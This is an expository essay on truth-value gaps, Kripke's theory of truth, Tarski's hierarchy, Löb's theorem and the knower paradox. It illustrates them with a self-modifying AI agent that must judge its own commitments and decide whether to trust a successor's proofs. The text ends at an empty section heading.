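# Truth-value gaps and partial predicates for AI agents that judge their own commitments

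## Why can an agent not simply check its future self against its own standards?

A sentence has a truth-value gap if it is neither true nor false. A partial predicate holds of some things, fails of others and is undefined for the rest. Logicians use both chiefly in theories of truth, to contain the liar paradox, the contradiction that follows from the sentence "This sentence is not true". The paradox matters for AI agents because an agent that judges its own plans needs a predicate such as "true" or "meets my standards", and a similar contradiction can arise when that predicate also applies to the agent's own judgements. One remedy is to leave the predicate undefined in the cases that cause the contradiction. Some logicians instead count certain sentences, called gluts, as both true and false, and others replace truth with justification, degrees of truth or probability.

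A separate difficulty comes from a theorem about proof that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem limits what an agent can prove about a later version of itself that reasons in the same way.

### An agent that acts only on proof

An agent might approve a plan only after proving that the plan meets its standards, which are the conditions it wants its actions and future states to satisfy. One of the plans may be to replace the agent's own program. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a machine, the Gödel machine, in 2003. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) classes it as a "proof-carrying gate", meaning that the machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after an internal search finds a proof that the rewrite is worth making.

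Engineers normally rely on tests, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studied such agents with Marcello Herreshoff, gave a reason to insist on proof in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the 2013 post that announced their paper. A test leaves some chance of error, and an agent that rewrites itself many times takes that chance with every rewrite. If each rewrite carries an independent 1% risk of disaster, the agent has only about a 37% chance of getting through a hundred of them unharmed. Proofs from true axioms add no such risk. Yudkowsky granted that the model is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", but compared it to a chess player with unlimited computing power, arguing that someone who cannot describe even that player has not understood the game. A commenter on the post thought that work on one model, out of a vast number of possible ones, would probably never become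 relevant. This objection has some force against the model as engineering advice, but less against the logical results, which hold for any consistent system that contains some arithmetic and draws its conclusions by fixed rules.

Suppose that the agent keeps a list of commitments. A commitment is a sentence to the effect that the agent will satisfy some standard, and it is met if the sentence is true. The list has five entries:

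- (A) Tomorrow's log records no deletions.
- (B) Commitment A is met.
- (C) Commitment C is met.
- (D) Commitment D is not met.
- (E) Every commitment on this list is met.

The agent can settle A by reading tomorrow's log, and B has the same truth value as A. C is what logicians call a truth-teller. Whether the agent marks C as met or not met, the mark will be correct, and no fact about the world favours either mark. D is a liar sentence, since marking it as met makes it false and marking it as not met makes it true. A single deletion in the log makes both A and E false, regardless of the other entries. If there are no deletions, whether E is true depends on C, D and E itself.

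Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, called a sentence grounded if one can trace its truth value, step by step, to sentences that do not involve truth. A and B are grounded, C and D are not, and E is grounded only if something is wrong with the log.

Even a designer who would never write D can create a paradox by accident, as an example from Kripke shows. Jones asserts that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false, which is an ordinary claim. But suppose Jones says nothing else about Watergate, and Nixon has asserted that everything Jones says about it is true. If Nixon's other assertions about Watergate are evenly split between true and false, then each of the two sentences is true if and only if it is false. The wording doesn't reveal the paradox, which depends on what Nixon happened to say. An agent's list of commitments can have the same problem. "The last commitment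 on the list is not met" is harmless when it refers to a later entry, but if someone deletes the entries below it, it refers to itself and becomes paradoxical.

### How a sentence comes to be about itself

Banning self-reference from the agent's language does not work either, unless the ban extends to arithmetic, because sentences can be coded as numbers. Kurt Gödel's method assigns a number to every symbol of the language, and then a single number to every string of symbols and every proof. Any scheme works if a machine can convert expressions to numbers and back. Operations on sentences then become operations on numbers, so a system that contains elementary arithmetic can reason about them. In what follows, F is the formal system in which the agent reasons, meaning its axioms and its mechanical rules of inference, and ⌜S⌝ is the code number of the sentence S.

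The diagonal lemma turns coding into self-reference. For every formula P(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence G such that F proves G ↔ P(⌜G⌝), where "↔" abbreviates "if and only if". The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* works by feeding a formula its own code number. Slightly simplified, it goes as follows:

1. Let sub(m, n) be the code of the formula that results from taking formula number m and putting the numeral for n in place of its variable. This is a mechanical operation, so F can calculate with it.
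2. Let Q(x) be the formula P(sub(x, x)).
3. Q(x) has a code number, q. Put q in place of x, and let G be the resulting sentence Q(q), which is P(sub(q, q)).
4. Now sub(q, q) is the code of whatever results from putting q into formula number q. That result is Q(q), in other words G. F can verify this calculation, so F proves G ↔ P(⌜G⌝).

The lemma yields only an equivalence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns that G and P(⌜G⌝) have the same truth value, but nobody has shown that they have the same meaning, so calling G a sentence "about itself" is a figure of speech. The equivalence is enough for the paradoxes. Kripke concluded that self-referential sentences are as legitimate as arithmetic itself.

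### The contradiction, and Tarski's way out

Let Met(x) be the agent's predicate for "the sentence with code x is true". The agent will want every instance of the schema Met(⌜S⌝) ↔ S, or in words, "'S' is true if and only if S". The logician Alfred Tarski made this schema the test of an adequate definition of truth. Applied to the formula ¬Met(x), where "¬" stands for "not", the diagonal lemma delivers commitment D, and three lines finish the job:

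1. D ↔ ¬Met(⌜D⌝), by the diagonal lemma.
2. D ↔ Met(⌜D⌝), by the schema with D for S.
3. Met(⌜D⌝) ↔ ¬Met(⌜D⌝), from lines 1 and 2.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives this argument for Tarski's theorem, that any theory that extends first-order arithmetic and contains the schema is inconsistent. Weaver's *Truth and meaningfulness* (2025) states more generally that no consistent system with a minimum of expressive power can contain a truth predicate for its own sentences. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so an agent that reasons in an inconsistent theory and approves whatever it can prove acceptable will approve everything, including a plan to wipe the log.

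Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, traced the problem to "semantically closed" languages, which contain both names for their own sentences and a truth predicate that covers them. His solution was to define truth for one language, the object language, in a separate, richer metalanguage. Repeating this step gives a hierarchy in which L₀ has no truth predicate, L₁ has a predicate Met₁ for the sentences of L₀, L₂ has Met₂ for the sentences of L₁, and so on. Proof theorists still study the hierarchy as an axiom system called "ramified truth". *Tarskian Theories of Krivine's Classical Realisability* (2025) presents this system as arithmetic plus a series of truth predicates, each with axioms only for sentences whose own truth predicates have lower indices.

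On the agent's list, A belongs to L₀, and B becomes "A is met₁", a sentence of L₁. Nobody can write C as intended, because no index is lower than itself. The diagonal lemma still supplies a sentence Dₙ equivalent to "Dₙ is not metₙ", but it causes no paradox. Metₙ holds only of sentences from lower levels, so it fails of Dₙ. Dₙ is therefore true, and the predicate one level up applies to it. E becomes "every commitment of a lower level is met", which no longer covers E itself.

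Some current systems stop at the first step. *Qiana* (2026), a formalism for reasoning about formulas and the contexts in which they hold, has a truth predicate that satisfies the schema but cannot occur inside a quoted formula. The full theory is consistent because any model of the theory without the truth predicate can be extended by letting the predicate hold of exactly those quoted sentences that are true in the model. An agent with this language could express B but not "B is met".

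Kripke objected to the hierarchy of truth predicates because a speaker often cannot know which level to choose. Someone who asserts that all of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false means to cover every one of them, but some may concern the truth of what others said, and those others may have commented on further people. If the speaker chooses too low a level, the assertion fails to cover some of Nixon's utterances. The problem is worse if Dean asserts that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts the same of Dean. However the levels are assigned, at most one of these assertions can cover the other. Yet the facts often determine whether each is true or false. If Dean has made one other true statement about Watergate, Nixon's claim is false; if all of Nixon's other statements about Watergate are false too, Dean's claim is true. A defender of the hierarchy can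 reply that "true" in ordinary speech carries an unspoken index that the context fixes. Kripke found this unfaithful to how people talk. He wanted a statement to "seek its own level" according to the facts, and took this as a reason to allow truth-value gaps.

An agent that commits today to the correctness of all its successors' verdicts faces the same problem as Nixon's critic. The successors may judge plans, then judge those judgements, and nobody knows in advance how many levels they will use. A designer, unlike Kripke's speaker, can build successors that cannot use any predicate above a fixed level. But such successors could not assess the commitment under which they operate, because it sits above that level. Two versions of the agent that audit each other face the Nixon and Dean problem directly.

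### Löb's theorem

The agent might therefore stop asking which sentences are true and ask only which ones it can prove. Provability is easier in one respect, because F can define it. Checking a proof is mechanical, so there is an arithmetical formula for "y codes a proof in F of sentence number x", and a sentence is provable if some such y exists. The notation □S stands for the arithmetical sentence expressing that F proves S. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, stresses the difference between □S, which F can use inside its own proofs, and an outside observer's statement that F proves S.

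Replacing "met" with "provable" turns D into Gödel's sentence, G ↔ ¬□G, which is not paradoxical. A proof of G in F would yield a proof of □G and hence of ¬G, so if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is true. No contradiction follows, because F lacks the schema □S ↔ S.

An agent that wants to rely on its own proofs would like its formal system F to be not only consistent but sound, meaning that everything F proves is true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, F cannot express its own soundness in one sentence, because by Tarski's theorem it has no truth predicate for its own sentences. It can only express soundness as a schema, □S → S ("if F proves S, then S"), with one instance for each sentence S. Logicians call this schema a reflection principle. When S is ⊥, some refutable sentence such as 0 = 1, the instance amounts to ¬□⊥, the statement that F is consistent.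 By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system with elementary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so F cannot prove every instance.

*Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb, 1955) shows that F proves □S → S exactly when F proves S. The proof relies on three facts about provability.

- P1: if F proves S, then F proves □S.
- P2: F proves □(S → R) → (□S → □R).
- P3: F proves □S → □□S.

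Suppose that F proves □S → S for some particular S. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". F then proves each of the following lines:

1. □S → S, by assumption.
2. L ↔ (□L → S), by the diagonal lemma.
3. □(L → (□L → S)), from 2 by P1.
4. □L → □(□L → S), from 3 by P2.
5. □L → (□□L → □S), from 4 by P2.
6. □L → □□L, by P3.
7. □L → □S, from 5 and 6.
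8. □L → S, from 7 and 1.
9. L, from 8 and 2.
10. □L, from 9 by P1.
11. S, from 10 and 8.

When S is ⊥, the theorem becomes Gödel's second: a system that proves its own consistency, □⊥ → ⊥, also proves ⊥. Henkin's problem, mentioned in the title of Löb's paper, is whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. Commitment C becomes such a sentence when "provable" replaces "met". Then □C → C holds trivially, so C is provable by Löb's theorem, whereas nothing decides C when it is about truth.

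Löb added a version in ordinary language at the suggestion of a referee, Henkin. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A", where A is any sentence. If B is true, then so is A. B is this very conditional, so B is true, and therefore A is true. The argument doesn't use the word "not", so removing negations from the agent's list would not block it.

An agent could instead use the definition of provability that the logician J. Barkley Rosser introduced in 1936, which counts a proof of S only if no proof of ¬S has a smaller code number. F can prove its own "consistency" in Rosser's sense because it has a proof that 0 ≠ 1, and Rosser's definition discards any proof of 0 = 1 with a larger code. But this does not rule out an ordinary proof of 0 = 1, so it gives no assurance to an agent worried that its successor will find one.

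### Why the agent cannot accept its successor's proofs

Let Safe(a) abbreviate "action a leaves no deletions in the log". The agent considers building a successor that also reasons in F and performs an action only after finding a proof in F that the action is safe. By inspecting the successor's program, the agent can prove for each action a:

- If the successor performs a, then □Safe(a).

What it needs in order to approve the successor is:

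- If the successor performs a, then Safe(a).

The missing step is □Safe(a) → Safe(a), meaning that if F proves an action safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, F proves this implication only for actions that it already proves safe. If the agent has found a proof that an action is safe, it can derive the implication but doesn't need it. For any other action, the agent cannot use the implication, even though its successor will act only on proofs that the agent would have accepted had it found them first. If F proved the implication for every action, it would also prove every action safe, including erasing the log.

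An agent that reasons in a consistent system cannot prove that whatever the same system proves is true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. It arose in their most straightforward formalism for "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very like themselves. They found technical ways around it but described the underlying puzzles as only partly solved. Work on self-improving AI still has to allow for the obstacle. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes it to rule out full certification of a successor and settles for approximate trust over a bounded horizon.

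None of this is evidence against F. Gödel's and Löb's theorems concern what F proves about itself, and a stronger system may well prove F sound. Löb's theorem can also help agents. Levine describes a program, FairBot, that cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Suppose two FairBots meet, and let S be "both FairBots cooperate". If S is provable, each program finds the proof it needs and cooperates, so the system proves □S → S, and by Löb's theorem it proves S. This case differs from the log because a proof of cooperation causes the cooperation, whereas a proof that an action is safe does not make it safe.

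### Two problems

The agent thus faces two problems. It must express "my later judgements will be correct" without contradiction, which Tarski's theorem limits. It must also trust proofs it has not seen from a reasoner like itself, and there the obstacle is Löb's theorem. The problems are connected because the agent would like to prove that its successor is sound, but without a truth predicate it cannot even express that soundness in one sentence.

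Solving the problem of stating the standard need not solve the problem of trust. Löb's proof does not use the notion of truth, and □S is an ordinary arithmetical sentence, true or false for every S, with or without a theory of truth. Suppose the agent gets a consistent truth predicate, and F now includes the axioms for it. The agent can then write "everything that F proves is true". But if F proved that sentence, and if the axioms allowed the step from "'0 = 1' is true" to 0 = 1, then F would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out for a consistent F. In Tarski's hierarchy, a system with a suitable truth predicate for the level below can prove the lower system sound, which helps the agent trust a weaker successor but not one as strong as itself. A logic with gaps could help only if it also blocked a step that Löb's proof needs, such as the one from lines 5 and 6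 to line 7, which uses the assumption □L twice.

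## How can a standard be left undefined for some cases?

Partial predicates matter mainly for the problem of stating the standard. Tarski's theorem rules out a predicate "met" that correctly sorts every sentence of the agent's own language into true and false, but not one that is undefined for some sentences and correct for the rest. Bas van Fraassen, Robert Martin and others had already proposed that paradoxical sentences fall into truth-value gaps, but Kripke thought most of this work "mere suggestions, not genuine theories", because almost nobody had specified a language that could describe its own syntax and also contained its own truth predicate. Kripke specified one in a 1975 paper, which *Kripke on truth* (2011) calls the most influential publication on truth and paradox since Tarski's of 1935.

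### Two sets instead of one

A classical predicate is true of the things in one set and false of everything else. Kripke gave the truth predicate two sets, an extension and an anti-extension. If we treat "met" the same way, its extension contains the sentences it is true of, and its anti-extension contains the sentences it is false of. No sentence belongs to both, but a sentence S may belong to neither, and then "S is met" has no truth value. Kripke denied that "undefined" is a third truth value, just as a function that is undefined for some numbers does not have an extra number as its value there.

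The agent also needs rules for compound sentences with undefined parts. Kripke mostly used the "strong" rules of the logician Stephen Kleene. "Not S" is true if S is false, false if S is true, and undefined if S is undefined. "And" and "or" work as usual when both halves have truth values. The remaining cases are below, and the order of the halves doesn't matter.

| One half | Other half | "And" | "Or" |
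|---|---|---|---|
| true | undefined | undefined | true |
| false | undefined | false | undefined |
| undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

"Every" works like a long "and", so one false instance makes the whole sentence false, even if other instances have no truth value. "Some" likewise works like a long "or", so one true instance is enough to make the sentence true. A compound sentence has a truth value whenever the truth values of its parts settle it.

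### From empty sets to a fixed point

Kripke explained his procedure by imagining someone who is learning the word "true". The teacher's rule is that one may call a sentence true exactly when one may assert the sentence itself. The rule is immediately useful for "snow is white". It is no help at first with sentences that contain the word "true", but the learner can work up to many of these in rounds. For the agent's predicate the procedure is:

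1. Start with both sets empty, so that "met" is undefined for every sentence.
2. Evaluate every sentence of the language by Kleene's rules. Sentences without the word "met" get their ordinary truth values. So do a few sentences that contain it, such as "0 = 0 or C is met".
3. Make the true sentences the new extension and the false ones the new anti-extension.
4. Return to step 2 with the new sets.

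Let J be the rule that turns one pair of sets (X, Y) into the next pair. A fixed point is a pair for which J(X, Y) = (X, Y). At a fixed point, S and "S is met" are both true, both false or both undefined, so either can replace the other in ordinary contexts. Logicians call such truth transparent. *The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth*, a set of MIT course notes, points out that transparency is weaker than Tarski's schema. When S is undefined, the biconditional "'S' is met if and only if S" is undefined too, so not every instance of the schema is true, and Tarski's theorem does not apply.

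J has a fixed point because it is monotone, which means that adding sentences to X or Y never removes any from the result. This holds because filling gaps elsewhere never changes a sentence that already has a truth value. "S is met" keeps its truth value because S stays in the same set. A negation keeps its truth value if the negated sentence does. A true "or" has a true half, which stays true and is enough whatever happens to the other half, and a false "or" has two false halves, which both stay false. The same reasoning covers "and", "every" and "some", so by induction it covers all sentences. It would fail for a "not" that turned undefined sentences into true ones, because the negation would become false if the gap were filled with "true", so the agent's language cannot contain such a word.

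The first round can only add to the empty sets. If round n + 1 keeps everything from round n, then applying J to both shows that round n + 2 keeps everything from round n + 1. So no sentence ever loses or changes a verdict. Because a language has infinitely many sentences, the finite rounds may not be enough. We then pool the results of all the finite rounds and continue through rounds labeled by the infinite ordinal numbers ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. The process must stop, because every round that changes anything gives a verdict to at least one more sentence, and the sentences would eventually run out. The pair at which it stops is a fixed point.

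A finite list of commitments needs only finitely many rounds. *On the Semantics of Generative SPARQL* (2026), a paper on a database query language, proves that, in general, repeated application of a monotone rule to a finite set stops after at most as many increases as the set has members.

The fixed point built from the empty sets is also the least one, meaning that every other fixed point contains it. Let P be any fixed point. P contains the empty pair, so by monotonicity J(P) contains the result of the first round. Since J(P) = P, P contains that result too. The same reasoning applies to each later round, up to the last, which gives the fixed point built from the empty sets.

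### The verdicts on the agent's list

Suppose tomorrow's log has no deletions. Commitment A does not contain the word "met", so it is true in the first round and enters the extension. In the second round "A is met" is true, so B enters too. Nothing changes after that. C is the sentence "C is met", so it could get a truth value only in a round after it had already got one, which never happens. D never gets a truth value for the same reason.

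E amounts to "A is met, and B is met, and C is met, and D is met, and E is met". By Kleene's rules, it is true only if all five parts are true, and false only if at least one is false. The first two are true and the other three are undefined, so E, the claim the agent most wants to make, is undefined. To make E true, the agent has to remove C and D from the list and also restrict E to "every *other* commitment on this list is met", which becomes true in the third round. If the agent only removed C and D, E would still be undefined, because its value would depend only on "E is met", making it another truth-teller.

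If the log does contain a deletion, A is false in the first round, and both B and E are false in the second. So the agent can find out that E has failed but never that it has succeeded. But under Kleene's "weak" rules, which Martin and Peter Woodruff used in related work, a compound is undefined whenever any part of it is. E would then be undefined however many deletions the log contained, because C and D are undefined. That seems a good reason for an agent to prefer the strong rules.

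The construction also handles Dean's and Nixon's sweeping claims about each other. Nixon's claim becomes false one round after some other statement of Dean's becomes true. Dean's claim gets its truth value in a later round, once Nixon's other statements have theirs. Kripke defined the level of a sentence as, in effect, the round in which it gets its truth value. Two versions of the agent that audit each other therefore don't need to settle in advance whose claims have the higher level. But if they have said nothing except their sweeping claims about each other, both claims stay undefined.

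The agent also keeps the finite levels of Tarski's hierarchy, because Kripke showed how to define their predicates from the single partial one. For example, "met₁" means "is met and does not contain the word 'met'", and it is defined for every sentence.

### Grounded, paradoxical and intrinsic sentences

Kripke defines a sentence as grounded if it has a truth value at the least fixed point. As long as the log is clean, A and B are grounded, and C, D and E are not. Other fixed points reveal differences among the ungrounded sentences.

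If the procedure starts with C already in the extension, "C is met" is true, so J keeps C there, and by monotonicity the sets grow to a fixed point in which C is true. Starting with C in the anti-extension leads to a fixed point in which C is false. Neither starting point works for D. At a fixed point, D has the same status as "D is met", which D denies, so making D true or false would put it in both sets. Since no sentence may be in both, D has no truth value in any fixed point. Kripke called such sentences paradoxical. Only a theory that admits gluts could put D in both sets.

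A fixed point is intrinsic if no truth value it assigns conflicts with one assigned in any other fixed point, and a sentence is intrinsic if some intrinsic fixed point gives it a truth value. C is not intrinsic, because it is true in some fixed points and false in others. Kripke's example of a sentence that is intrinsic but ungrounded is "Either this sentence or its negation is true", which is true in some fixed points and false in none.

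A sentence can be true in some fixed points and false in none without being intrinsic. Walsh (2024), in *Modal Definability in Kripke's Theory of Truth*, calls a sentence "inevitable" if it can take one truth value but not the other. Walsh's example of an inevitable sentence that is not intrinsic is "C or not C", where C is a truth-teller. Under Kleene's rules, this sentence is true only where C has a truth value, and any truth value given to C is arbitrary.

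E is intrinsic. It can be false in a fixed point but never true, because its truth would require D to be met. If E is in the anti-extension, "E is met" is false, and that one false part makes E false. One can add this verdict to any fixed point without changing the verdicts already there, so it conflicts with no fixed point. Kripke noted that there is a largest intrinsic fixed point, which assigns as many truth values as possible without making arbitrary choices. An agent that used it would mark E as not met and leave C and D open. This seems better than the least fixed point's answer, since a list that contains D can hardly have all its commitments met.

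The agent needs a fixed point to use, but Kripke declined to recommend one, though he thought the least "probably the most natural model" of the intuitive concept of truth. Fitting (1994), in *A Theory of Truth that prefers falsehood*, studied fixed points in which a truth-teller is false, on the grounds that nothing supports its truth except itself. He argued that this policy is plausible and has good mathematical properties, but not that it is correct. An agent that followed it would refuse any commitment whose only support is its own approval, which is the cautious choice for a safety standard.

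Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap object to this freedom to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth*, they hold that the facts and the meanings of the other words should determine how "true" applies. If every fixed point is acceptable, the facts and meanings do not determine this, because two agents with identical information could disagree about C without either being mistaken. Singling out one fixed point as correct would remove the difficulty. But Kremer and Rivello (2023), in *Notes to The Revision Theory of Truth*, report that Kripke, in correspondence, sided with a reading on which the teacher's rule is all there is to the concept of truth. That rule fits every fixed point equally well, so it does not single one out.

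### Supervaluation

Kleene's rules leave many harmless logical truths undefined. If C has no truth value, neither does "C or not C". *The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth* notes that even "every true sentence is true" has no truth value. An agent that wanted to argue by cases that the log is safe whether or not C is met could not assert the first premise, "either C is met or it is not".

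Supervaluation, a method of van Fraassen's that Kripke adapted, avoids this. It uses every completion of the current extension and anti-extension, meaning every way of sorting the remaining sentences into met and not met. Each completion is an ordinary classical interpretation. A sentence is true if it is true in every completion, false if it is false in every completion, and otherwise undefined. This rule is also monotone, because adding to the two sets leaves fewer completions, and whatever held in all the old ones holds in all that remain. So there is again a least fixed point.

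"C or not C" is now true, since every completion makes one half true. Neither half is true on its own, because which half is true varies between completions. "C or D" stays undefined, because it is false in any completion that marks C as not met and D as met, and true in others. Both sentences join two undefined halves with "or", but only the first is true, so the agent cannot work out the status of a disjunction from the status of its halves. Stern (2018), in *Supervaluation-Style Truth Without Supervaluations*, argues that this happens in any scheme that keeps all the truths of classical logic. The agent can again argue by cases, but a true disjunction such as "plan 1 or plan 2 is acceptable" may no longer mean that there is an acceptable plan to be found.

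We can also count only consistent completions, which makes "no sentence is met together with its negation" true. Kripke's strictest version counts only completions whose met sentences form a maximal consistent set, one to which no further sentence can be added without contradiction. This makes "of every sentence and its negation, one is met" true as well, although no fixed point determines which one it is for D.

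The strictest version also makes E false. Given what is on the list, E implies that D is met, and D implies that D is not met, so no consistent set contains both. Every admissible completion therefore leaves out D or E, and E is false in all of them. With unrestricted completions, E stays undefined because some of them mark all five commitments as met. *Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited* (2025) points out that a restriction must leave at least one admissible completion at every stage. If none remained, every sentence would be vacuously true in all admissible completions.

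### Revision theory

Herzberger and Gupta independently developed a rival approach that does without gaps. In revision theory the agent starts from a guess that marks every sentence as met or not met, evaluates all sentences classically on that guess, takes the results as its new guess, and repeats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the aim is to model the reasoning that leads to paradox and not to block it. Here is what happens to the last three commitments if the log is clean and the agent first guesses that all five are met:

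| | Guess | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | met | met | met | met | met |
| D | met | not met | met | not met | met |
| E | met | met | not met | not met | not met |

C keeps its mark from the guess, so if it started as "not met" it would stay not met throughout. D switches in every round. E becomes not met once D's failure in round 1 takes effect, and it stays not met because its own failure is enough to keep it false. E would end up not met under any other guess too. The process continues into infinite rounds, where settled sentences keep their marks and unsettled ones, such as D, may receive either mark. Gupta and Belnap call a sentence categorically true or false if it settles on that value whatever the guess. So A and B are categorically true, E is categorically false, and C and D are neither.

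Revision theory thus gives the same result for E as the largest intrinsic fixed point. Unlike the least fixed point, it also distinguishes C from D. But its early verdicts are unreliable. An agent that stopped after round 1 would have recorded that every commitment was met.

### How hard is the least fixed point to compute?

For the five commitments, the agent needs only to read the log and apply J a few times. Standards that generalise over unlimited numbers of sentences, such as every verdict that any successor will ever reach, are harder. The simplest interesting case is the language of arithmetic with "met" added. Kripke stated that the sets definable in its least fixed point are exactly the Π¹₁ sets, which are those definable by a formula that begins "for every set of numbers" and otherwise quantifies only over numbers. Speranski (2017), in *Notes on the computational aspects of Kripke's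 theory of truth*, credits John Burgess with proving that the least fixed point is Π¹₁-complete. A computer program could therefore translate any question about membership in a Π¹₁ set into a question about whether some sentence is true in the fixed point.

The quantifier over sets comes from defining the least fixed point by closure conditions instead of building it in rounds. *The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth* lists twelve such conditions, such as "if S is in the set, so is 'S is met'". A sentence is true in the least fixed point if it belongs to *every* set that satisfies all twelve.

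The truths of the least fixed point form a Π¹₁-complete set, which is far beyond the reach of computers. No program can list them, though a program can list all the theorems of a formal system by searching through the possible proofs. Reaching the least fixed point also takes infinitely many rounds. "0 = 0" becomes true in the first round, "'0 = 0' is met" in the second, and so on. The sentence that everything in this sequence is met becomes true only in the first round after all the finite ones. Speranski extends such sequences through every ordinal that a program can describe. The process ends only at the first ordinal that no program can describe, which logicians write ω₁ᶜᴷ. Meadows proves this directly in *Infinitary Tableau for Semantic Truth*.

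Choosing another fixed point doesn't make the problem easier. *Adequate conditionals and Kripke's theory of truth* (2024), which extends the construction to conditionals, proves that every fixed point of its version is at least as hard as the Π¹₁ sets. Burgess also surveyed revision theories. According to Kremer, the fixed-point and revision-theoretic sets of truths range in complexity from Π¹₁ to the next level, where definitions need two alternating quantifiers over sets. Axiom systems can describe the strong Kleene fixed points as a group but cannot single out the least one.

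The agent will therefore have to stop early, and Kleene's rules have an advantage here. Since the sets only grow, every early verdict is final as long as the underlying facts are right, and the agent loses only the verdicts that would have come later. Each round that a program can describe is also simpler than the end result, according to Speranski, whereas with supervaluation every round after the trivial ones is already as hard as the Π¹₁ sets. Even so, the first round over arithmetic contains every arithmetical truth, and no program can list those either. In practice the agent would have to replace "true" in step 2 with something like "verified so far", which keeps early verdicts safe but leaves more sentences without one. If it then finds no verdict on a commitment, it often cannot tell whether one would have appeared in a later round or, as with C and D, never.

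## Do gaps also work for knowledge, belief and obligation?

Besides applying "met" to its own judgements, an agent may ask what it knows, what it will believe tomorrow and what its standards require. None of these notions obeys the full schema for "met", which is "'S' is met if and only if S". For example, a sentence can be true without anyone knowing it. But half of the schema is enough for a contradiction if the agent can also reflect on its own reasoning.

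### The knower paradox

Let KS abbreviate "the agent knows the sentence with code ⌜S⌝". Replacing "met" with "known" turns commitment D into the sentence κ, "The agent does not know κ". Two principles about knowledge seem hard to deny:

- Truth: KS → S, for every sentence S.
- Necessitation: from a proof of S, infer KS.

Together they yield a contradiction:

1. κ ↔ ¬Kκ, by the diagonal lemma.
2. Kκ → κ, by truth.
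3. ¬Kκ, from 1 and 2, because if the agent knew κ, then κ would be true and the agent would not know it.
4. κ, from 1 and 3.
5. Kκ, from 4 by necessitation.

This is the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. Montague's 1963 theorem shows that adding both principles to the standard axioms of arithmetic produces an inconsistent theory (as stated in Gorbow 2023, *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*). Provability obeys necessitation but escapes the paradox because, by Löb's theorem, a consistent system cannot prove every instance of the principle that whatever it proves is true.

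Beliefs can be false, so an agent that speaks only of its beliefs can give up truth. That alone does not make it safe. Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, examined seven principles that a designer might give an artificial agent, with K standing for either knowledge or belief ("∧" means "and"):

| Name | Principle | In words, for belief |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | KS → S | What the agent believes is true. |
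| Self-trust | K(KS → S) | The agent believes that if it believes S, then S is true. |
| Arithmetic | KS, if S is a theorem of elementary arithmetic | The agent believes arithmetic. |
| Closure | K(S → R) → (KS → KR) | The agent believes what follows from its beliefs. |
| Consistency | ¬(KS ∧ K¬S) | The agent never believes both a sentence and its negation. |
| Positive introspection | KS → KKS | If the agent believes S, it believes that it does. |
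| Negative introspection | ¬KS → K¬KS | If the agent does not believe S, it believes that it does not. |

Bolander's version of Montague's theorem is that truth, self-trust, arithmetic and closure are inconsistent together. The proof uses the argument above twice, once as plain reasoning and once inside the agent's beliefs. By arithmetic, the agent believes that κ implies ¬Kκ. By self-trust, it believes that Kκ implies κ. By closure, it then believes that it does not believe κ, and therefore believes κ.

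Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that the contradiction arises even without the assumption that whatever the agent believes is true. The agent already believes κ and believes that it does not believe κ. By positive introspection, it also believes that it does believe κ, so its beliefs are inconsistent.

Bolander proved that an agent with perfect introspection cannot have consistent beliefs, even without self-trust. Suppose such an agent believed κ, which is equivalent to the claim that the agent does not believe κ. By closure it would believe that it does not believe κ, and by positive introspection it would believe that it does. Consistency rules this out, so the agent does not believe κ. But then by negative introspection it believes that it does not believe κ, so by closure it believes κ, which is a contradiction. The argument does not assume that any of the agent's beliefs about the world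 are true, or that the agent thinks they are.

### "My standards require"

KS can also be read as "my standards require S", meaning that S holds in every outcome that meets those standards. The principle that KS implies S (Truth) then fails, because the standards may require a log without deletions even when the log contains some. So Montague's contradiction does not arise.

Three of the other principles are worth keeping. Arithmetic is harmless because its theorems hold in every outcome. Closure lets the agent derive "do not delete file 7" from "do not delete anything". Consistency is necessary because no outcome could satisfy inconsistent standards.

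Self-trust, the principle that the standards require their own fulfilment, also sounds right, but together with arithmetic and closure it implies that the agent violates its standards whatever it does. Let N be the sentence "My standards do not require N". By the same reasoning as inside the agent's beliefs, the three principles imply that the standards require N, which makes N false. This is not a contradiction, because all the principles so far except truth hold if the required sentences are exactly the consequences of arithmetic together with every instance of KS → S. But an agent that approved only plans satisfying all its requirements would never approve any plan.

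Positive introspection is a better addition. It says that if the standards require an undeleted log, they also require that they require it, which is useful for an agent that guards its standards against change. Without self-trust, the combination is consistent, because arithmetic, closure, consistency and positive introspection are all true when "required" is read as "provable from arithmetic and the statement that the log has no deletions". The standards then do not require N, so N is true and does no harm. Negative introspection would bring back Bolander's contradiction, and an agent has little reason to want it, because it would require the standards to leave out everything they happen to omit.

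### Which sentences can the agent safely reason about?

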